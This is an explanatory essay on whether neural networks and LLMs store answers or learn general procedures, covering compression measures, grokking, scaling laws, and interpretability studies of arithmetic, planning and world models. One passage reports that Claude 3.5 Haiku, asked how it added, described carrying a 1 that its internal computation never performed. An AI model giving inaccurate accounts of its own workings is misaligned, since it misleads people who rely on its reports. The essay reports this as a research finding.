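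They used tiny recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, on artificial languages such as correctly matched brackets. They ran a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the ones that score best. For a language with two types of bracket, the search started from a perfect network that took 579 bits to describe. With the description-length penalty, it found a 327-bit network whose loss on new strings was 2 per cent above the theoretical minimum. With the usual L1 and L2 penalties, it produced networks of 1,629 and 2,248 bits, with losses 16 and 21 per cent above the minimum. L1 and L2 led the search away from a perfect solution because slightly worse procedures fitted the training strings better.

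These searches began at the right answer, so they don't show that a description-length penalty would help a network find it from scratch. Gradient descent can't use this penalty, because the length of a fraction doesn't change smoothly as a weight changes. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that anyone could train an LLM this way. They do show that a low training loss, even together with small weights, isn't enough to make a general procedure the preferred solution.

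### Measuring what a network has absorbed

Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length to measure how much general information a model absorbs when developers train it further on a particular task. It is the prequential total minus the bits needed to send the same number of new examples using the final model. For the network that learned to add, sending new sums takes no bits, so the excess is the full 5,500 bits. The memorising network took 5.5 million bits to train on half the sums, but sending 500,000 unseen sums would take another 5.5 million. Although it has stored a great deal, its excess is zero because none of that information helps with new sums.

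The paper proves that the excess is never negative on average, as long as no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data. It works through simple mathematical examples, including random labels, for which the excess is close to zero. It doesn't report measurements on an LLM, which the researchers leave to a companion paper. The measure would be easy to apply, because it needs only the losses from the first pass through the training data and the final loss on a test set.

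Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a similar quantity, called regret, that doesn't need a test set. Regret is the prequential total minus the final model's loss on its training data. It is 5,500 bits for the adding network and 5.5 million for the memorising one, so here a larger number is worse. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, and that a small regret limits how much worse the network can do on new cases than on its training data.

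They tested this on 540 image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100. The regret closely tracked the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, with correlations above 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). On CIFAR-10, the best rival measure reached 0.84, and the only other one based purely on the model's complexity reached 0.25. But the proof doesn't cover networks that fit their training data badly, or that memorise it so strongly that the weights almost identify the labels. Such memorisation is one of the main things people would want to detect in an LLM. The team also hasn't yet tried the measure on transformers or language.

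### Whether good compression shows that a model has learned a general procedure

A short rule that fits a lot of data can be expected to work on new cases, for a mathematical reason. At most 2^k rules can be described in *k* bits, so there are few short rules, and a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version of this result. If a rule of 2,000 bits fits 500,000 randomly chosen sums, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on less than 0.3 per cent of sums chosen in the same way. For a table of 5.5 million bits, the same formula gives an error limit of more than 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

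The shortest program that fits the training sums can fail on sums that were not chosen in the same way. Suppose that none of the training sums involves carrying. A program that adds each column separately and ignores carrying would fit them all, and it would be shorter than a program that adds properly. But it would output 15 for 58 + 67. Minimum description length would still select it, because the longer program fits the training data no better.

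The same paper shows how this can happen when a language model writes out its reasoning. In a problem with several parts, an early part may produce a number that matches the final answer throughout the training data. A model that can read all its earlier steps may learn to copy that number, because copying is simpler than solving the rest of the problem. In the experiments, with enough data, models that read everything and models that read only the current part both did well on problems like those in training. But the models that read everything failed on problems only modestly longer, while the others stayed accurate on much longer ones.

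An LLM's compression rate is also an average over many kinds of text. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that applies only to rare inputs adds little to their measure, however useful it is for those inputs. If sums make up a tiny part of web text, an LLM that adds perfectly will have almost the same loss as one that has memorised common sums and guesses the others.

Strong compression of new text, like Chinchilla's, is therefore good evidence that a model is more than a list, because a list doesn't help compress text that isn't on it. But compression isn't good evidence that the model has a general procedure for any particular task. To check for one in addition, someone would have to test the model on sums that are unlikely to be in its training text, including sums longer than any it trained on, or find the procedure in its weights.

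## Why does training produce general procedures instead of stored answers?

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training data, and a network with enough weights can do this by storing the answers. Yet such networks often do well on new cases. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how puzzling this is by training networks on data with no pattern to learn.

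"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" describes an experiment with a network called Inception, which had about 1.65 million weights. The network was first trained on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with random labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". It learned every random label, but classified only 9.8 per cent of new photographs correctly, about as many as guessing would. When trained on the true labels, the same network again got every training photograph right, but it also classified 85.8 per cent of new ones correctly. Its capacity was the same both times, so capacity can't explain why it generalised only once.

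Until then, the usual explanation for generalisation was that models are too limited to memorise. A straight line can't pass through 100 points scattered at random, so if it passes through 100 real measurements, they probably follow a straight-line rule. Statisticians can measure how many labellings a type of model can fit, and a low number guarantees good performance on new cases. But that guarantee is worthless for a network that can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what Inception has. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the same puzzle a decade later.

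Inception also generalised well without weight decay or random cropping, two forms of regularisation that might have explained its performance. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, raised its accuracy on new photographs only from 85.8 to 86.0 per cent. Training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs helped more.

In a further test, the team randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A single network can therefore find the pattern in the true labels while memorising the false ones.

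### How much a model can store

An LLM has far less storage capacity relative to its training data than Inception had. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) measured how much transformers can store by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down, and no rule could shorten it. They calculated how many fewer bits the strings took with the trained model's help, and counted that saving as memorised. As they added strings, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 barely raised this limit.

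These models had at most 20 million weights, so applying the figure to an LLM is an extrapolation. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could store 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.017 bits per token. Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia to about 2.7 bits per token, assuming a token averages four bytes. At that rate, the model could hold less than 1 per cent of its training text. Even if all 16 bits of every weight stored text, it could hold less than 3 per cent.

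The model therefore can't contain the whole text, but we can't infer from this what it does contain. The same 31.5 gigabytes could hold about 95 billion tokens of exact passages, a huge collection of statistics about which words follow which, general procedures, or some of each.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. The models began to do better on new text once the training set held more information than they could store. The researchers suggest that a model with no storage left has to share information between passages, and that this sharing leads to generalisation. With the largest training sets, models given the first 32 tokens of a passage completed it correctly about as often for unseen passages as for training passages. Correctly completing a passage is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored it. It may be stronger evidence for commercial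 LLMs when the passage appears many times in the training data.

A lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because Inception could have memorised all its training labels and still learned the pattern. Researchers have studied this more closely in small networks that first memorise their training data and later generalise.

### Generalising long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where counting starts again after the last number, as it does on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3. Their best-known example is division with 97 numbers instead of 12. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

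The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, but by about a million it got nearly all the unseen divisions right too. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. One of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday, according to Beckmann and Queloz (2026) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

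The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. For a related task, when the training set was about a quarter of all examples, removing another 1 per cent raised the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, the accuracy on training and unseen examples rose more closely together. On some tasks, the network never generalised. When it had to compute *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* on the 97-number clock, it only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the examples.

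### The procedure inside one network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

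The network adds by rotating. On an ordinary clock, 8 o'clock is 240 degrees from the top and 7 o'clock is 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. To do this with 113 positions, the network's embedding gives each number *a* the values cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a fixed angle. The later layers combine the two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry:

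cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

A similar formula gives the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The cosine is 1 when *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

With only one angle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one, which scores 1. If *w* is 14/113 of a full turn, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of that size almost complete a whole number of turns. If *w* is 35/113 of a turn, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five angles (14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would total 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would total about 1.4.

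Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five angles made the loss much worse. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

They then looked back at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. From then until about 9,400 passes, the rotation procedure grew steadily while accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. In the last stage, up to about 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised answers, even though its weights already held most of a general procedure.

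### Why the general procedure wins

Nanda and colleagues think weight decay favours the rotation procedure because it needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea into a competition between two circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that in two-layer networks, weight decay removes the angles the final procedure doesn't need.

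But weight decay isn't always necessary. Nanda's networks needed it or some other regularisation to generalise, whereas Power and colleagues switched it off to produce their longest delays before generalisation. They also found that random noise in the training steps helps, so several things may favour the general procedure.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that many small transformers generalised without delay, even though they had room to memorise every training example. They explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how many passes a network needed to memorise random answers, and separately how many it needed to solve unseen divisions. Small networks found the general procedure before they could have memorised the data, while larger ones memorised faster and generalised later.

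In their experiments, networks took longer to memorise data that filled more of their capacity. Data that filled a tenth of it took about 37 passes, and data that filled half took about 3,100. The researchers used these results to predict that on clocks with more than about 168 numbers, no size of network would consistently memorise first. Tests with 197 and 199 numbers matched the prediction. Accounts of generalisation rarely produce successful predictions like this, though this one covers only one task and one family of networks. The networks also stored only about 0.8 bits per weight, so the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found does not apply to all networks.

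Even on a single task, the procedure a network learns depends on the details of training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for modular addition. Simple one-layer networks without attention used about half as many angles as there are numbers on the clock, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

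### Whether larger models do the same

Modular arithmetic follows one short rule with no exceptions, unlike most text. *Omnigrok* (2022) found late generalisation with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and appeared only in a slightly non-standard set-up. LLM developers also usually train on most of their text about once, so a model has no long period of repeated training on examples it already fits.

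*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten stages in the training of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model's loss on different groups of training passages settled at different times, and its scores on related test questions improved later, so there was no single moment when it switched from memorising to generalising. The loss had to settle on more passages before scores rose in mathematics and programming than before they rose on common-sense questions. OLMoE sends each token through a selection of smaller networks called experts, and the selections for different passages became more alike after the loss had settled. This could mean the model was starting to use shared procedures.

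However, Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised when its loss became low and stayed low. They acknowledge that, in a single pass through the data, this can happen before the model has trained on the passage. "Memorised" may therefore already involve some generalisation. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li's team trained each version further before testing it, so the delay might not come from the original training alone.

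Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million weights on web text and tested whether each gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one. They separated the tests by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy earlier in training on phrases that had appeared than on phrases that hadn't.

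This fits the idea that models learn particular phrases first and the rule later. Random divisions of the tests rarely produced such long delays. But phrases that appear in web text probably also contain more common words, which may be easier for other reasons. So the experiment is good evidence that the model improves on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but weaker evidence that it replaces one method with another.

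### What scaling laws predict

Researchers can predict the loss of a large model much better than they can predict its methods. A common formula, known as a scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponents published with Chinchilla are 0.34 for *a* and 0.28 for *b*, so doubling the number of weights cuts the second term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18 per cent.

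The formula also shows how far a bigger model can make up for less data. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so at a fixed cost, 1 per cent more weights means about 1 per cent less data. The best split is where the gain from the extra weights exactly cancels the loss from the missing data, which happens when

0.34 × A/N^0.34 = 0.28 × B/D^0.28

At this point, the term for the weights is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the term for the data. Unlimited weights would reduce the weights term to zero, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the total loss. That allows D to shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. The result isn't very sensitive to the exponents. If both were 0.35, the factor would be about 7.

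*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, rounds the factor to 10 and compares it with human learning. It estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The essay therefore concludes that people must learn in a way that larger versions of current models won't match. This inference is reasonable if the formula holds far beyond the sizes that researchers have tested.

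But the formula predicts only the average loss, which hardly depends on whether a model has a procedure for any one task. So we can't use it to predict whether a given increase in data will lead a model to replace stored sums with a procedure for adding.

### Theories of why simple solutions win

There are several theories of why networks of any kind generalise. One is based on the path that gradient descent takes. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which it fits if the weights add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts, so it ends at (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. This tendency towards small weights, without any added penalty for large ones, is called implicit bias.

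Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights in linear models, which only multiply inputs by weights and add the results. They accept that this doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others. It also doesn't rule out memorisation, since the same procedure found weights that fitted randomly assigned labels.

Other theories start from the number of weight settings that produce each behaviour. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier findings that networks with random weights tend to compute very simple functions, which is called simplicity bias. Other researchers drew random weights until they found a network that fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, although the tasks were very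 easy. In those cases at least, the preference for simple solutions seems to come from the network's design.

The volume hypothesis is that gradient descent finds general solutions because they take up more of the space of possible weights. A procedure that still works after small changes to many weights fills a much larger region than a table of stored answers that needs every weight to be exact. Solutions in large regions also have shorter descriptions, because their weights can be written with fewer digits.

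Scherlis and Belrose estimated the sizes of these regions by moving away from a trained network's weights in random directions until its predictions changed. They found that networks that generalised badly occupied smaller regions, as the hypothesis predicts. For a language model with 31 million weights, the chance of landing in its region at random was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than writing out every weight in 32 bits would take, so the estimate is more useful for comparing networks than as a true description length. They think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which only the loss and the starting distribution of weights affect what training finds, is probably false for real networks.

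Singular learning theory, which Watanabe published in 2009, describes how quickly such a region shrinks as the permitted loss gets closer to the minimum. If the loss is *w*² for a single weight *w*, cutting the permitted loss to a hundredth shrinks the range of acceptable weights to a tenth. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range shrinks only to about a third. The range is proportional to the permitted loss raised to the power 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The lower exponent indicates a simpler solution, because the weight needs less precision. Researchers use this exponent, called the local learning coefficient, to track the complexity of networks during training. But the mathematics describes ideal Bayesian learning, which takes every possible setting of the weights into account, and gradient descent may behave differently.

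These theories make it less surprising that networks generalise, but they don't predict which procedure, if any, an LLM will learn for a particular task. Yang and colleagues, whose compression measure closely tracked generalisation in image networks, note that researchers still debate whether the general principle of preferring simple explanations works for networks with far more weights than examples.

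### Rewarding correct answers

The later training stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems could favour either stored answers or general procedures. A model that practises the same problems repeatedly can earn the reward by storing their answers, but a general procedure is a better way to earn it if the problems are varied enough.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this stage as a way of producing more data, because the model attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times and trains on its successes. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding. According to the essay, developers also pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each separate skill, such as polishing a Word document, which suggests that learning one skill doesn't help a model much with the next. But a company might also buy those examples to make a partly general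 procedure more reliable, so its spending is only indirect evidence of what the weights contain.

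## What have researchers found inside the models?

Nanda and colleagues could work out their network's rotation procedure because the network had one layer and one task. An LLM has dozens of layers and handles almost every subject people write about, so researchers usually choose one small task and look for the parts of the model that do it. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

### How researchers find and test a feature

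Each layer of a transformer outputs a list of numbers for each token. Most of these numbers take part in many unrelated patterns rather than standing for one thing, such as whether the text mentions a bridge. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the whole list that each stand for a recognisable thing or property.

A list can hold more features than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. If a list has two numbers but must hold three features, the model can give them the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows on paper, these point 120 degrees apart. The model can compute how active a feature is by multiplying the list by the feature's pattern, number by number, and adding the products. If only the first feature is active, the list is (1, 0) and the totals for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative totals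 to zero then leaves only the active feature's total.

If the first two features are active together, the list is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when few features are active at once. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this is usually true of text, since a passage about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to involve quantum physics.

Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features again. It rewrites the LLM's list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry must be zero, then rebuilds the original from it as closely as possible. Each entry in the longer list is a candidate feature. Researchers guess what it stands for from the inputs that activate it most.

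In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's LLM Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to mentions in different languages, to pictures of the bridge, and to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". Its activity peaked only when that bridge appeared, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

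A feature could match the bridge this closely and still have no effect on the output, so researchers also change the feature's activity and watch what happens. When a user asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI and didn't have one. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it does in ordinary use, where its activity never gets that high.

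### Three accounts of how LLMs add

Researchers have studied addition more closely than most tasks, partly because a model could do it by storing answers or by following a procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four LLMs with 6 to 70 billion weights, using short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems.

Researchers used activation patching to find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one part with what that part had produced for "21 + 17 =". If 158 became less likely and 38 more likely, the part mattered. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a few attention operations copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the middle and later layers then produced the answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5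 per cent, were enough for most of the model's performance on arithmetic.

Many of these units, which researchers call neurons, follow simple rules. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Several such neurons can together produce the answer to 226 − 68 without any one of them storing it. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, only 158 gets a boost from all three.

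Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to such rules, then switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons didn't raise the correct answer's score enough, though there was no shortage of them. The researchers concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

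They also tracked Pythia-6.9B, one of the four models, from the first saved stage at which it did arithmetic well to the end of its training. The rules built up gradually, and the team found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. This is unlike grokking, in which a general procedure displaces memorised answers. But the team didn't examine the earliest part of training, so memorised answers might have come first.

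*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a method closer to the rotation procedure. The researchers tested three LLMs with 6 to 8 billion weights, including two that Nikankin's team had studied, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, the activity for a number combines a position on a line with positions on four circles, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The researchers call the combined shape a helix.

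Adding 36 and 59 this way takes 6 steps round the circle of ten and then 9 more. That makes 15 steps, or one full turn plus 5, so the sum ends in 5. The circle of 100 gives the whole sum, 95, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers on the circle of ten are 36 degrees apart, so it is easier to get the last digit right there.

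Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J, the smallest model, a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted activity for the right one. Inserting all of that activity raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Inserting only the part the helix describes raised it by up to 7.21, while a curve fitted with ordinary powers of the number raised it by only 3.09. They traced the helices for the two numbers to the last token, where layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate how the layers combine the two helices into one, the central step of the procedure.

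The third account, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM released in October 2024 whose size Anthropic hasn't published. The researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate most of Claude's calculations, and used it to trace which features influenced which others on a single prompt. They then tested the result by changing features in Claude itself.

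Researchers found that a model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, using features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to activate a feature for sums "near 92". The other works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Possible answers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is close enough to select 95 over 85 or 105, and no step in this account corresponds to carrying a 1.

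However, when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that it learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. People therefore can't rely on a model's description of its own method.

### Stored answers, a procedure or a mixture

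These accounts conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Nikankin describes a neuron that is active whenever the first number is even as a rule of thumb, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as reading from the circle with two steps. The two teams may be describing some of the same neurons, one by listing what each neuron responds to and the other by finding a pattern that many share.

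Claude's method of addition is best described as a mixture of memory and procedure. Its feature for 6 + 9 is a stored entry, like one in the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. Combining that entry with an estimate of the total's size is a procedure, which lets Claude answer many sums correctly with only a small stored table. The entry is also useful in many contexts where the addition isn't written as a sum.

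Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used the same feature, for 6 + 9, in citations of academic papers. In one, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Nobody had asked the model to add, and 1959 wasn't in the text. A stored list of sums wouldn't explain how the model used one of them to complete a citation.

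But the procedure may not work for long numbers, because the estimate must be within about 5 of the true sum however large that sum is. For 36 + 59, that allows an error of about 5 per cent, but for a sum of about a billion it allows only 5 parts in a billion. The school method of adding column by column has no such limit. An LLM can add one column at a time if it writes out its working, but these studies covered only answers that the models gave without written steps.

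Even with numbers of one or two digits, the older models were unreliable. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums right, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 98 per cent. The helix explained less of what happened in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. All three are far smaller and less capable than today's best models, which may add differently.

### Intermediate steps and words chosen in advance

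Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin". It could have stored a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

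They tested this by replacing the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", although "Dallas" was still in the text. A stored sentence linking Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce this result. The swap also worked for places other than US states, but some of these needed a stronger change, so the procedure may not work the same way for every kind of place.

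Similar experiments separated an operation from the word it applied to. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same features were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave synonyms of "small". This resembles the system of variables and operations that Marcus predicted, at least for a few common words.

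A model trained to predict the next token can also prepare for later ones, as it does when writing rhyming poems. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", because a comparison was a good way to reach the planned word.

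When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, inserting "green" produced a line about a meadow, so the change affected more than the last word. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined, possibly because the method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

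### Whether models represent the situation behind the text

A model that predicts moves in a game could keep track of the board, or it could learn which moves tend to follow which. A "world model" is an internal representation of a situation and how it can change. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in transformers that predict moves in Othello, which is played on a 64-square board. The training text listed only the squares where players had placed their pieces. The models nearly always predicted legal moves, and a separate classifier could infer the state of the board from their internal activity.

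*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests of whether a model's moves are legal are too easy. It gives the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A model that chose columns at random, using no information about the board, would still make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are almost never full.

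They instead compare different sequences that lead to the same situation. If two Othello openings produce the same board, the same moves are legal afterwards, so a model with a coherent representation of the board should treat the openings alike. One of Li's models, trained on artificially generated games, did well on this test. Another, trained on championship games, usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. The original tests hadn't revealed this difference between the models.

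The team also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after the team randomly altered the distances, and some on random routes. In the table, a model has a consistency score of 1 if, whenever two routes with the same destination have led to the same place, it allows the same continuations after both.

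| Training routes | Weights | Consistency score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89.3 million | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest after random changes | 1.5 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

All three models predicted legal turns almost 100 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. A classifier could identify the current intersection from each model's activity in more than 90 per cent of cases. But when the team replaced 10 per cent of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, it reached the destination by a valid route only 8 per cent of the time.

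The researchers then tried to draw a map that would fit the directions each model produced. Even for the model trained on random routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

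The results of both studies suggest that variety in the training data matters. A driver on the shortest route rarely passes through unusual places, and a championship player rarely makes absurd moves, so a model can predict their choices without representing every situation correctly. Random routes and artificial games cover many more situations. But the model trained on random routes scored only 0.50 for consistency even though it handled detours well, so it did well on a practical test without a coherent map.

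These were small models that had each learned one task. Vafa and colleagues also gave LLMs puzzles about which of three people sat in which seat. GPT-4 solved all of them when the clues gave a complete arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for consistency when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. This shows that an LLM can give good answers while having inconsistent representations, though GPT-4 is an old model and the result may not hold for current ones.

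### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets as ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained these paths by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer would make the same advance.

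Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted planets' positions in systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If the model already used mass and distance to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn the force.

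The model's predictions of the force were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit those predictions, and got a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One formula used the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't include distance. When they gave the correct masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same search recovered Newton's law for every group.

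This is good evidence that the transformer hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. It doesn't show that the transformer had only memorised orbits, because the transformer predicted new ones. Kepler's ellipses are also a general procedure, and someone can use them to predict a planet's position without knowing what a force is. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes predicting what happens next from capturing the mechanism behind it, and notes that the first study left the reason for the failure unclear.

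The same researchers found something similar in Othello. They took models trained to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The models often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. Training on the next move does little to make a model distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. A next-token objective can thus produce a representation that is good enough for prediction but not for answering other questions about the same situation.

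### Concepts available for many tasks

Most of these studies examine one task at a time. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reported evidence that recent versions of Claude have a small set of representations that they use across many tasks. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory, which holds that most processing in the brain is specialised and unconscious, and that information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a shared workspace.

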